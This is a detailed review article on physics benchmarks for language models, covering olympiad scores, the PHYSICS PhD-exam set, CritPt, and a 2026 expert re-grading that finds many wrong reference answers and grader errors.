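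Part of the gain came from reading graphs more accurately. One question shows a radio signal with peaks at 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 MHz, and the contestant needs those values to work out how gas moves in the Milky Way. Without the figure reader, the model typically read 0.05, 0.16 and 0.28. The tool reduced the average error from 0.015 to 0.004 MHz. Removing only the figure reader lowered the agent's total from 23.5 to 22.8, though five attempts are too few to firmly establish that difference. Removing the reviewer lowered it to 22.4.

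HiPhO shows the same weakness across many olympiad papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 86% of the marks on problems stated entirely in text and 67% on those that required reading data from a figure.

The same model can also score quite differently on the same paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools scored 21.4 points when marked by human experts for *Physics Supernova*, 22.7 (out of 29.4) in HiPhO, and 24.1 when marked by two gold medallists for *ScienceArena*. The spread of 2.7 points is larger than the gain from the Physics Supernova tools. The HiPhO rule may inflate scores, as Huang argues, because a right answer earns full marks even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, but the highest of the three scores came from human markers. How a team enters the figures and splits up the problem probably also affects the score.

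Luo and colleagues trained P1-VL, a family of open-weight vision-language models, on 8,033 problems from textbooks and olympiads. Their olympiad problems stop at 2023, so none of the test papers was in that training set, although the Qwen models they started from came out after the 2025 exam. The larger P1-VL scored 21.0 on the 2025 IPhO, and 22.1 with an agent program that checks and revises its solutions. P1, a related model that can't process images, scored 21.2. Access to the figures apparently didn't help on this paper, and Huang suspects that misreading a figure can do more harm than not having it. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, had the highest model score, 25.2, and was the only system to reach gold on all thirteen HiPhO papers. The best student scored 29.2 on the theory paper.

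### Five perfect scores

Huang's agent solves the paper one part at a time, with its earlier answers in view. For the second problem, it writes four solutions to each part, merges them in pairs, and then merges the two results. For each merge, the model is told to find the errors in the two solutions and write a correct one. For the other two problems, the agent starts with two solutions to each part and also checks whether an answer depends on a measurement from a figure. If so, the model measures the figure three times, usually by writing Python code that counts pixels, and the agent keeps the median. Huang turned off web search.

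The merging was necessary because Gemini 3.1 Pro made sign errors in two linked parts of the problem on Cox's timepiece. Both parts concern the force on a mass that has moved a distance X from its central position. The force is proportional to X and pushes the mass further away. In 5 of 20 first attempts at the earlier part, the model put a minus sign in front, which turns the force into one that pulls the mass back, as a spring does. In 5 of 20 attempts at the later part, it started from the correct formula but added a minus sign while copying it. Huang suspects that the model adds the sign because its training data contained so many examples of springs.

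A single attempt at each part would get both parts right about 56% of the time. When the model had two solutions with opposite signs, it always chose the correct one. The agent gets a part wrong only when all four first attempts are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.4% if the errors are independent.

Older models also lost many points on the same part. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 3.0 of the 6.7 points for Cox's timepiece in *Physics Supernova*. The medallists who marked GPT-5's solution for *ScienceArena* gave it no points on the first two questions of this part, because it missed a constraint on the total force and then derived detailed equations for the wrong situation.

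Huang marked somewhat generously, forgiving minor omissions and giving full marks for a graph if the agent described it precisely enough for a student to draw. A strict examiner might have taken off a few tenths of a point in some runs, but the physics was right in all five.

The paper that the agent solved was also not quite the one the students had. Huang had Gemini 3.1 Pro look for errors in the problems and official solutions, confirmed three by hand, and made corrections:

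- On the graph of orbital speeds, the curve falls too steeply beyond the edge of the bulge. Since v²r/G is the mass inside radius r, it can't decrease as r grows, but on the printed curve it does. A contestant who reads a point near the peak accurately gets a mass more than 25% above the official value and loses the mark.
- The radio signal with the three peaks contradicts the diagram that goes with it. In the diagram the gas moves away from the Sun, which lowers the frequency of its signal, but the peaks are at raised frequencies. Huang reversed the axis.
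- The official solution to a question about bubbles contains an algebra slip. Its numerical answer is correct.

Huang found no earlier mention of these errors, so the other teams presumably used the paper as printed. Few points depend on them.

Contamination is harder to assess. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 19 February 2026, seven months after the exam, and the official solutions had been on an unofficial website since at least September 2025. Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. As Huang points out, that date usually refers to the first stage of training, on general text, and developers can add newer problems in the later stages that teach reasoning. The wrong minus signs are some evidence against memorization, since a model that had memorized the official solution would be unlikely to get the sign wrong a quarter of the time.

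### The 2026 paper

An exam paper written after a model's release is a better check on whether the model is relying on memory. The 2026 IPhO brought nearly 400 students from 84 countries to Bucaramanga, Colombia (Simmons, 2026, *High schoolers compete in European and International Physics Olympiads*). They sat the theory exam on 8 July, according to the organisers' bulletin (Physics in action, 2026, *Minds at the Summit*).

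Three weeks later, *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), a promotional article on the Beijing news site 千龙网, reported that Xiaoyi, an assistant from the Chinese company Huawei known in English as Celia, had scored 28.6 of 30 on the theory paper. According to the article, the assistant took part officially, on the students' problems and under the official marking standards, and the IPhO secretariat called the result a "historic milestone". No such statement has turned up on the organisers' site. The article gives neither the number of attempts nor the names of the markers. The score is so far only Huawei's claim, though the assistant can't have seen the solutions if it worked on the problems during the olympiad.

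That result is believable because publicly available models have done as well on the same paper. *ScienceArena* tests fourteen models, all released by May 2026, on thirteen recent olympiad papers in physics, chemistry and biology. Six of them scored 29.75 of 30 on the 2026 IPhO: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. They may all have lost the quarter point on the same small item. The lowest score among the fourteen models was 20.75.

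Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models being tested, marks the answers. The team had tested its judging method on five models' answers to the 2025 physics and chemistry papers, which gold medallists had also marked. For every model and exam, the judge's total was within one point of the medallists'. The team reached this agreement only after adding the medallists' reasons and rules for awkward cases to the judge. Because the team tuned and tested the judge on the same answers, the judge's errors on new papers are probably larger.

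Scores can also vary between runs. In repeated runs on the 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.7's scores differed by up to 2.5 points, while GPT-5.5 always got 29.75. Posing the parts of a problem one after another instead of all at once raised GPT-5.5's score on the IPhO from 20.80 to 25.63, and all four models in the comparison improved on all four exams.

Comparing scores on the 2025 and 2026 IPhO papers gives some idea of how much contamination contributes. All fourteen models were released between the two exams, so only the 2025 solutions could have been in their training data at release. If memory were the main source of their scores, they should have done better on the 2025 paper. Instead, all fourteen did better on the 2026 paper, averaging 27.1 points against 23.2.

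The comparison between the two years is imperfect because the 2026 paper may have been easier and the team changed its method. For 2025, all models worked from text, with descriptions in place of the figures, whereas eight of them saw the original pages for 2026. This change made little difference in a separate test on twelve questions that depend on an image, where models earned 72.8% of the marks with the image, 71.7% with a careful description, and 49.9% with neither. The team also cautions that it used the models through an online service after the exams, and the provider may have updated a model since its announced release. It treats only Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on two 2025 papers as properly held out. The model scored 24.1 of 30 on the IPhO and 36.71 of 60 on the International Chemistry Olympiad.

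High scores on the IPhO don't carry over to every olympiad. On the 2025 European olympiad, which emphasises short, unconventional problems, the fourteen models scored between 8.2 and 23.6 of 30, and only six reached the 16.5 points that HiPhO requires for gold. GLM-5.1 was one of six models that scored 29.75 on the 2026 IPhO, but it scored 8.2 on the European paper, which had been public for ten months when the model came out.

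## The PhD-exam benchmark also called PHYSICS

Physics doctoral students at American universities have to pass a qualifying exam before starting research. These exams cover a whole physics degree, while Olympiad papers assume little beyond school physics. The pass mark is typically between 40% and 70%. In March 2025 researchers at Yale, New York University and the University of Notre Dame released 1,297 problems from such exams as a benchmark called PHYSICS. In October 2026 the team published a rebuilt version with 1,034 problems. The best score rose from 59.9% on the first version to 90.4% on the second, only partly because models had improved.

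Researchers have confused the benchmark with the PHYSICS corpus from Shanghai. Tu and colleagues, for example, tested their models on the Shanghai corpus but cited the Yale-led paper for it.

### The 2025 version

The 1,297 problems cover classical mechanics, electromagnetism, quantum mechanics, atomic physics, optics, and thermodynamics with statistical mechanics, and 298 of them include a figure. Seven annotators typed up the problems and solutions, and a second annotator and the authors checked each one. Feng, Zhao and colleagues call the annotators experts, but all seven were second- or third-year undergraduates.

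The grader used SymPy to compare formulas and passed the answers it couldn't match to GPT-4o. A problem's score was the fraction of its answers that were right. OpenAI's o3-mini came first with 59.9% on the 1,000 test problems, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 44.3% and o1-mini with 43.6%. A workshop abstract on the same benchmark lists DeepSeek-R1 as the best model, with 45.4%. Human experts, each given ten problems and enough time, typically scored 70% to 80%. The team concluded that even the leading models had "fundamental weaknesses" in scientific reasoning.

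An appendix prints examples of model errors, and several of them are actually errors by the people who built the benchmark. One problem asks how relativity shifts the ground-state energy of a particle in the potential ½mω²x². To lowest order, relativity adds −p⁴/(8m³c²) to the kinetic energy, where p is the momentum. The average of p⁴ in the ground state is ¾(mħω)², so the shift is

ΔE = −(3/32)(ħω)²/(mc²).

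The reference answer has 15/32 in place of 3/32, which makes it five times too large, although the annotators quote the correct average of p⁴ when they explain GPT-4o's error. GPT-4o's answer has 1/8 (4/32), which is also wrong but much closer to the correct value.

Another problem is to prove that the magnetic field **B** = B₀(x**x̂** − y**ŷ**)/a obeys Maxwell's equations in empty space. This requires the curl of **B** to be zero, which it is, because the x-component depends only on x and the y-component only on y. InternVL2.5's response and the reference solution both give zero, but the annotators marked the response wrong and gave the curl as 2B₀/a. A third problem is to find how much speed a flashlight in space gains from its own light in two hours, but the problem statement gives neither its power nor its mass. GPT-4o assumed 10 watts and 1 kilogram and applied the same formula as the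 reference solution, and the annotators counted this as an error too.

The team also published a grading error. The code compared only the right-hand sides of hc²/(λ + δ) = E and hc/(λ + δ) = E, and marked the equations as matching because both sides were E. Feng and colleagues describe the equations as equivalent, although their left-hand sides differ by a factor of c, the speed of light.

### Rebuilding the set

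For the 2026 version, Feng and colleagues had language models solve each problem without seeing the reference answer. An auditor then compared the models' answers with the reference, and a separate reviewer checked each batch. Hiding the reference matters because a checker who sees it first tends to look for a fault in the response, as the UGPhysics annotators did with o1-mini.

The checks led to corrected reference answers in 245 of the 1,034 released problems. A final review removed 75 more problems with confirmed defects, bringing the total removed to 263.

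The final review covered only problems that all five leading models had missed. These are a good place to look for defects, but removing them can only raise the leading models' scores. A model that solves 91% of the 1,034 remaining problems would score about 85% with the 75 removed problems put back, assuming it failed all of them. That increase is fair if every removed problem was defective. The review would also have missed any wrong reference answer that one of the five models matched, perhaps because it had memorised the printed solution, so only the earlier checks could have caught those errors.

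Models also did the checking, including two of the models tested, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. If these two share a misconception, it may have ended up in a corrected reference answer, and they would then get credit for it. Their advantage on text problems is probably small, since Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, came within two points of GPT-6 Astra. But comparing models wouldn't reveal a misconception common to all current ones. Ansari and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this benchmark, used physicists as reviewers when they re-graded six other benchmarks.

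### One verdict per answer

An LLM judge now decides separately whether each answer matches its reference. One problem about a spherical capacitor has four reference answers, so a response receives four verdicts. The headline score is strict accuracy, which counts a problem as solved only if every verdict is positive. A response with three of the four capacitor answers right scores zero on that problem, but would score 75% under partial credit, the rule from 2025.

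A problem counts as solved only if every answer is right, so the chance of failing it grows with the number of answers. A model with an independent 95% chance on each of the four capacitor answers gets all of them right only 81% of the time. Weaker models lose more points under this rule. On the text-only test problems, GPT-6 Astra got 94.9% of individual answers right and solved 90.4% of the problems, a gap of 4.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 got 74.9% of the answers right and solved 61.5% of the problems, a gap of more than 13 points.

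The rule can also change which subject looks hardest. Averaged over all 53 models, quantum mechanics has the lowest strict accuracy, 25.7%, but its problems also have the most answers, 2.91 on average. When each answer is scored separately, accuracy in quantum mechanics rises to 43.6%, above electromagnetism and classical mechanics, which are both around 39%.

The judge is GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model that is also one of the 53 models tested. Its strict accuracy on the text-only test problems is 85.5% when it judges its own responses, but 80.6% when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judges the same responses. This 4.9-point drop is larger than the gap between the leading models. GLM-5.3-Flash may favour its own answers, or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may be stricter with every model, which would lower all the scores.

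### Scores on the rebuilt benchmark

The test portion has 794 problems, 192 of them with a figure. The table gives strict accuracy for ten of the 53 models. The last column covers only the problems with figures and is calculated from the two columns before it. DeepSeek-R1 can't process images.

| Model | Text-only problems (%) | All problems (%) | Problems with figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4 | 91.1 | 93 |
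| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.9 | 90.4 | 92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.5 | 87.2 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.2 | 87.0 | 83 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.5 | 85.3 | 84 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82.7 | 82.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.1 | 73.8 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 35.5 | 31.7 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.6 | 28.2 | 21 |

On text, the best OpenAI model and the best open-weight model are too close to rank, with a difference of 1.8 points and a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.8. Qwen3.8-27B was ahead in classical mechanics, thermodynamics and optics, and GPT-6 Astra led by about six or seven points in atomic physics and electromagnetism.

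Most open-weight models did far worse, and 41 of the 49 solved fewer than half of the text-only problems. These results are weak evidence about current open-weight models, because the team tested many old or small ones. ChatGLM3-6B, the weakest, scored 2.0%.

The leading models differ more on problems with figures than on text-only problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved about 93% of the problems with figures and Qwen3.8-27B about 83%, a gap that is unlikely to be chance with 192 problems. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better on these problems than on the others, so a figure alone doesn't seem to make a problem harder for it, though the physics may also be easier, since many of these problems involve simple circuits and mechanical set-ups. Small models drop the most when problems include figures. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google, fell from 35.5% on text to about 20% with figures.

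### DeepSeek-R1 in both versions

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and appears in both tests, so any change in its score comes from the benchmark and how the team ran it. A fair comparison has to use partial credit for both years, as the table does for seven text-only models.

| Model | 2025 version (%) | 2026 version (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 74.1 | +29.8 |
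| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 32.2 | 43.3 | +11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.5 | 40.3 | +8.8 |
| Phi-4 | 29.1 | 43.4 | +14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.7 | 38.6 | +9.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 12.1 | 50.2 | +38.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.8 | 57.6 | +50.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's score rose by almost 30 points, passing the 2025 record by 14, although the model had not changed. GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit score of 94.6% is about 50 points above DeepSeek-R1's old score. Roughly 30 of those points come from changes to the test, and the other 20 from newer models.

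The four ordinary chat models in the table gained between 9 and 14 points, which is probably about what corrected references, removed problems and a new judge would add. The three reasoning models gained far more, probably because of the output limit. In 2025 the team noted that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often hit the 10,240-token limit before finishing their answers. They listed "excessively long reasoning" among the models' failures and gave an example in which DeepSeek-R1 was still working when its output ended. In 2026, cut-off responses made up only 37 of the 3,977 failures of the ten weakest reasoning models, a group that includes all three in the table.

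The 20-point gain from newer models is more substantial than it seems because scores had less room to rise. On the rebuilt set, DeepSeek-R1 missed 26% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra missed 5%. The improvement also appears between models of similar size. Under strict scoring, Qwen2.5-32B solved 19.4% of the text-only problems, and the slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 88.5%.

### The errors of Qwen3.5-9B

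Feng and colleagues analyzed the errors of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that fails about a quarter of the problems. They sorted the errors into six main categories and printed an example of each. These examples are mostly sound, unlike several of those from 2025.

Three of the examples are failures in physics or algebra. In one, someone magnetises an iron rod of radius R along its length, with magnetisation M, and bends it into a ring with a narrow gap of width w. The task is to find the magnetic field at the centre of the gap. A closed ring would have a field of μ₀M inside, and the thin slice of iron missing from the gap would have contributed μ₀Mw/(2R) of it, so the answer is

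B = μ₀M(1 − w/(2R)).

Qwen3.5-9B put electric currents on the two cut faces, where there are none, and got a field pointing the wrong way. In the second example, a uniform bar swings from a string. The model set up the energies correctly but halved one coefficient. It got frequencies of 0.84 and 1.33 times √(g/l) instead of 0.73 and 2.73, where l is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the third example, each molecule has two sites, and each site can hold a gas particle with either of two binding energies. Qwen3.5-9B gave one energy to each site and so solved an easier problem.

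In the example of a misread figure, the drawing shows two long cylinders and labels the inner radius b and the outer radius a. Qwen3.5-9B instead used the usual textbook labels, with a as the inner radius. Its formulas for the charge and the field are correct for those labels but have the wrong sign for the labels in the drawing.

The remaining two failures are less clear-cut. One problem asks for the smallest and largest momenta of neutrinos from the decay of 200 GeV/c pions. Qwen3.5-9B derived both correctly, 10 keV/c and about 85 GeV/c, but then wrote the smaller one as "≈ 0 GeV/c (or 10 keV/c)". The judge's rules don't allow answers that hedge between two values, so the problem counts as unsolved. A human examiner would probably have deducted at most one mark.

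The other problem is to find the frequency an observer measures when passing a light source at constant speed v. The reference answer includes the relativistic factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Qwen3.5-9B considered the relativistic formula but dropped it, reasoning that the question probably came from "Chapter 3", where the classical approximation would be expected. The problem doesn't mention a chapter or specify that v is small, so the model was apparently guessing at a source.

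The exam questions come from public sources, and several of the printed solutions refer to other problems by number, as solutions in a published collection would. The 2025 paper cites one such collection from 1994. Many of these problems may therefore have been in models' training data, and researchers now also train on the benchmark directly. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments that train on nine tenths of a set of 996 text-only PHYSICS problems and test on the rest. The 2025 version has 999 text-only problems, a similar number, so the training data probably includes reference answers that the PHYSICS team has since corrected.

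## CritPt: research-level problems

CritPt (pronounced "critical point") consists of new problems that working physicists wrote from their own research, unlike qualifying-exam problems, which have circulated for decades, often with printed solutions. Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign led the work, and more than 50 physicists at 30 institutions took part, from senior PhD students to professors. They released the benchmark in September 2025, and the best model without tools scored under 6%.

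### Seventy-one small research projects

CritPt has 71 challenges, each of which imitates a small research project. They cover 11 areas of physics, with 25 challenges in condensed matter, 17 in quantum information, and only two each in fluid dynamics and biophysics. Of the 71 challenges, 33 belong to more than one area. The team divided the challenges into 190 checkpoints. These counts come from the paper. A 2026 abstract for the American Physical Society, also titled *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, gives 75 challenges and 200 checkpoints.

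The contributors compare a challenge to a warm-up exercise that a supervisor might set a new graduate student. The methods already exist, but the student must work out how to combine them. Some challenges alter a published result, as a follow-up project would. Others apply a known method to a system it doesn't quite fit, or require a step omitted from a published derivation. A few draw on failed attempts and tedious calculations that physicists rarely write up. Experimental challenges involve designing or interpreting an experiment.

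Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. The contributor submitted a problem with a full solution, often more detailed than a journal paper, and revised both with the coordinators, usually over three or more rounds. They used language models' responses to find ambiguous wording and loopholes, but avoided tailoring problems to a particular model's weaknesses. Other physicists then reviewed the problem and checked the algebra.

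### An example from quantum error detection

The team published one challenge with its solution and keeps the answers to the other 70 private. The public challenge concerns quantum computers, which store information in qubits and risk an error with every operation. It uses a code that spreads two qubits of information over four physical qubits. Two checks can reveal an error but can't correct it, so the operator discards any run that fails a check. The task is to find the fidelity of the remaining runs, meaning how closely their final state matches the intended one. After each two-qubit gate, an error occurs with probability p, and all 15 kinds are equally likely.

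The first checkpoint uses a simpler state of two separate entangled pairs, each made with one gate. Three of the 15 errors leave a pair unchanged and the other 12 spoil it, so the fidelity before any checks is (1 − 12p/15)².

The second checkpoint adds the checks. The 12 harmful errors fall into three groups of four, and each group turns the pair into a different wrong state. Each wrong state therefore has probability a = 4p/15. The checks miss the damage only when both pairs suffer the same kind, which has probability 3a². Both pairs are intact with probability (1 − 3a)², so the fidelity of the runs that pass is

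F = 1 − 3a² / ((1 − 3a)² + 3a²).

With p = 1%, the checks raise the fidelity from 98.4% to 99.998%, and the operator discards 1.6% of the runs.

The last checkpoint is the challenge question itself. It concerns another state, prepared with five gates and a fifth qubit. Measuring that qubit reveals some of the errors, but an early error can now spread through later gates. Of the 75 possible single errors, the checks catch 68 and the other seven are harmless, so undetected damage requires at least two errors. The reference answer is 1 minus a ratio of two polynomials in p. The numerator starts with 16p²/25, and the polynomials have coefficients such as 253952/50625. Finding the coefficients by hand is laborious, but a short program could quickly run through all 16⁵ combinations of errors, about a million.

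### Answers in code

The model first solves the problem in ordinary text and formulas. A second prompt then asks it to put the final answer into a template, a short Python function that returns the answer. The grading code runs the function and compares the result with the expert's answer, by a method that depends on the type of answer:

- **Numbers.** The expert sets a tolerance that allows for how sensitive the result is to the physics and the numerical method. If the result is exact, the default is agreement to 12 significant digits. A model that had to give the rope tension from PHYBench for balls weighing 10 newtons would fail with 1.361 but pass with 10/(3√6) written as code.
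- **Formulas.** The code uses SymPy to test whether the two expressions are equal. Where SymPy's standard simplification isn't enough, the team wrote extra routines for the particular expression.
- **Functions.** Some formulas are too complicated for SymPy or have too many equivalent forms. The model then submits a working function, and the code compares its output with the expert's on inputs that the expert chose, including extreme cases.

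If an answer has several parts, every part must match. The function normally has 30 seconds to run, or longer if the expert allowed it.

CritPt asks for answers as code, which avoids the LaTeX conversion that probably caused PHYBench to mark GPT-5.6-Sol's correct rope tension wrong. But a model can still solve the problem and then copy the answer wrongly into the template. CritPt also uses no LLM judge, which might accept a wrong answer because it sounds plausible but might also recognize a correct answer written in another convention. To keep correct answers from being rejected for that reason, the problems specify the symbols, conventions and units.

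The team also made the answers hard to guess. Results in physics are often simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π, and in condensed matter physics very different materials can share the same one, so a model could give the right value without following the derivation. Each answer therefore usually contains something specific to the system, such as a decimal with several digits, a large integer or a long formula. Where a yes-or-no question is unavoidable, the team asks several related ones and requires all the answers to be right. However, long answers are also harder for the expert to get right, and one wrong coefficient in the reference makes every correct response fail.

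### The launch results

The team ran ten models five times on each of the 70 private challenges. The table gives the revised paper's percentages for five of the models, with GPT-5 in three versions. All the OpenAI reasoning models ran at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Challenges solved, average | Challenges consistently solved | Checkpoints, given the model's own earlier answers | Checkpoints, given the expert's earlier answers |
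|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with code and web search | 12.6 | 10.0 | 21.4 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5 with code | 10.6 | 8.6 | 20.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

GPT-5's 5.7% corresponds to 20 correct runs out of 350, and Claude Opus 4's 0.3% to one. The consistently solved rate is stricter than the average because it counts only challenges that a model solves reliably over the five runs. GPT-5 without tools consistently solved three challenges, which account for at most 15 of its 20 correct runs. At least five correct runs therefore came from challenges it solved only occasionally.

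Running code nearly doubled GPT-5's score, while web search added only seven correct runs out of 350. The team took this small gain as evidence that the answers can't be looked up.

For the checkpoints, the model works through the parts of a challenge in one conversation. In one version, it builds on its own earlier answers. In the other, it receives the expert's answer to each part before starting the next. Receiving the expert's answers raised GPT-5's score by less than five points, so mistakes carried over from earlier parts explain only a little of its failure.

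Because GPT-5 scored only slightly higher than its predecessor o3, the team suggested that a benchmark like CritPt might "resist new generations of models for a substantial amount of time".

### Scores since the launch

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs CritPt on new models and sends their answers to the CritPt team's grading server. Its tests on the original set use no agent harness (software that lets a model work in steps and run code). The Decoder, a news site, reported the company's first results after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The table shows how scores rose after that, with each score a mean@5 over all 70 challenges.

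| Model | Score on the original set (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (extra-high effort) | 35.7 |

The best score without tools thus rose about sixfold in little more than a year, but it has risen more slowly since mid-2026. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6-Sol. On Artificial Analysis' results page, *CritPt Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different effort settings, with 35.7%, 35.4% and 32.9%. With only 70 challenges, a score of 35.7% has a standard error of nearly six points, so CritPt can't reliably rank the leading models.

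The slowdown could mean that the remaining challenges are much harder, or that many of them are faulty. The team has since reviewed the challenges with other physicists, corrected errors, typos and underspecified statements, and released the revised set as CritPt v2. Models answer v2 with a code tool but no internet access, and have up to 50 turns per challenge. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on v2 with a more robust version of the grading code.

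Scores on v2 are higher. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, seven frontier models had each solved the same 30 of the 70 challenges in all five attempts when v2 was launched. Those 30 would give each model a score of at least 43%, more than any model has reached on the original set. The challenges, tools and grader all changed, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the increase.

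Artificial Analysis leaves those 30 out of its overall ranking of models and counts only the other 40, which it calls the hard subset. This keeps the test difficult, but nearly every faulty challenge that remained after the revision must be among the 40, since seven models are unlikely to match a wrong reference answer in all 35 of their attempts.

### The cost of private answers

Private answers keep the solutions out of training data, which works better than publishing everything and testing for contamination afterwards. Contamination is still possible, because a developer could pay physicists to solve the challenges and train a model on the results. Most of the challenges are also related to papers that the contributors have published, so a model may know the method and a similar result even though the exact question is new.

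Outsiders can't check the grading. The server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, allows ten submissions per account in 24 hours and returns only the fraction that were correct. Someone could submit one real answer with 69 dummies to learn whether that one passed, but testing all 70 this way with one account would take a week and wouldn't show why an answer failed. The cause could be a physics mistake, an error in copying the answer into the template, an overly strict tolerance or a wrong reference answer. On v2, a challenge also scores zero if the model runs out of turns or a safety filter blocks its response.

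Independent testing doesn't remove this difficulty. The CritPt team reports that Artificial Analysis validated its results, but the company used the same server and reference answers. Its tests can show that the team ran the models properly, but not that the reference answers are right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its CritPt scores from the same leaderboard, so a wrong reference answer lowers the score on every site that reports it. One advantage of a central server is that a correction reaches every model at once, as it did in the November regrading.

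Some challenges had defects despite 40 hours of work on each and several rounds of review. The team's own revision and an audit by Ansari and colleagues confirm this. In the audit, 54 challenges remained after expert review, and GPT-5.6-Sol solved 94.4% of them in at least one of four attempts.

Scores on similar problems also suggest that the original set understates what models can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, with code and access to the literature, solved 98% of them for an average of under 3 dollars each. Sous puts the same model at about 32% on CritPt. The gap can't be attributed to CritPt's defects alone, because the CritPt runs had no tools and Raju's problems may be easier. Agents did almost as well on Raju's problems without web access, which Raju attributes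 to models having memorised much of the literature.

Raju could investigate any disagreement between the reference answers and the model's responses, having access to both in full. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* that the model disputed some of the reference answers. A developer whose model disagrees with a CritPt reference answer sees only a slightly lower overall percentage.

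## The 2026 expert re-grading of six benchmarks

Wrong reference answers had already been found in UGPhysics, PHYBench, CritPt and the PhD-exam set, mostly because someone looked closely at a few failures. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, set out to count such defects. They had GPT-5.6-Sol answer questions from six benchmarks and asked physicists to find out why answers had been rejected. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed 250 rejected answers and attributed only 12 of the rejections to model errors.

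The paper also gives scores for five other models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But all 250 reviewed answers came from GPT-5.6-Sol, so the count covers only that model's failures.

### The six sets of questions

The audit covers only text problems whose final answers can be checked. From three of the six benchmarks, the team reviewed a random 100 of the English UGPhysics problems, the 100 PHYBench problems with published solutions, and 56 of CritPt's 70 private challenges. It lacked specialists for the other 14.

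HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, has 230 questions. The team left out 28 that have images. The exam's organisers accepted a question only if leading models of the time failed it. This keeps the exam hard, but questions with wrong reference answers easily pass this filter. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

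CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions in condensed matter theory, the study of how large numbers of interacting particles behave in solids and liquids. Researchers in the field wrote them. Some of the answers are expressions in quantum operators, where changing the order of two factors can change the meaning.

PRISM-Physics has 1,401 problems at three levels of difficulty. Each solution is a graph with arrows from every formula to the ones that depend on it, so code can check a derivation step by step. The re-grading team removed 549 problems that need an image and 19 with formatting or loading faults, then drew 100 at random from the remaining 833.

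### How the reviews worked

On HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, physics PhD students reviewed only the GPT-5.6-Sol answers that the original grader had rejected. The model had up to five attempts at each question on the first two benchmarks and one attempt on the other two. Each reviewer saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI model, then labeled the case a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error. If the question or its reference was defective, they chose "benchmark error" even when the response was also wrong. The team asked each student for 30 reviews and let them skip up to 15 questions outside their expertise.

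On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question, regardless of the model's answer. Each question had one reviewer, either a faculty member or a researcher endorsed by a faculty supervisor. Reviewers outlined their own approach before reading the reference solution, except on CritPt, where the reference solutions are private and reviewers solved the challenges themselves. They could use AI tools if they verified the results, but a reviewer who relied heavily on a model would probably reach the answer a model gives.

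The specialists repaired faulty questions where they could, by correcting the reference or adding a missing assumption. They repaired 29 of the 30 in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of the 21 in CritPt, and dropped the other three. On the remaining four benchmarks, the team dropped every faulty question.

### The causes of 250 rejections

The table gives the labels for the four benchmarks on which the physicists reviewed rejected answers.

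| Benchmark | Questions tried | Answers rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. Both compare formulas by fixed rules, which is why PHYBench gave a correct rope tension a score of zero. HLE-Physics uses an LLM judge and had only four grader errors, but at least 43% of its text questions were defective.

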